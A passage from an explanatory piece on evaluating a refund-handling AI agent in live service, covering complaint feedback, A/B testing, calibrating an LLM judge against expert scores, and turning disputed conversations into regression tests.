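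Complaints and ratings can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for. Anthropic warns that such feedback is sparse, comes from customers who choose to give it, leans towards severe problems and rarely includes an explanation. In the refund case, complaints may well reveal wrongful refusals, but they can miss forbidden refunds because the customers who receive them have no reason to complain. Comparing two versions of the agent on real traffic gives better evidence about what customers do, though a clear result can take days or weeks.

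The judge needs regular checks against conversations that experts have scored. According to TechEmpower's *evals for agentic loop applications* (2026), if the judge and the experts keep disagreeing, either the judge has changed or the scored conversations no longer resemble what customers ask. TechEmpower also recommends recalibrating the judge when its agreement with people falls below 75%. That threshold is too low for an agent that usually succeeds, because even a judge that passes everything could meet it.

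Failures from the live service can also become tests. Descript, which makes video editing software, replays real user projects through its agent and grades the results with rubrics. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) say in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that the system uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide development, and that it reports quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change. A refund team could turn disputed conversations into tests in the same way. Once a manager has decided what the agent should have done, code can use that decision as the reference answer when grading the next version.
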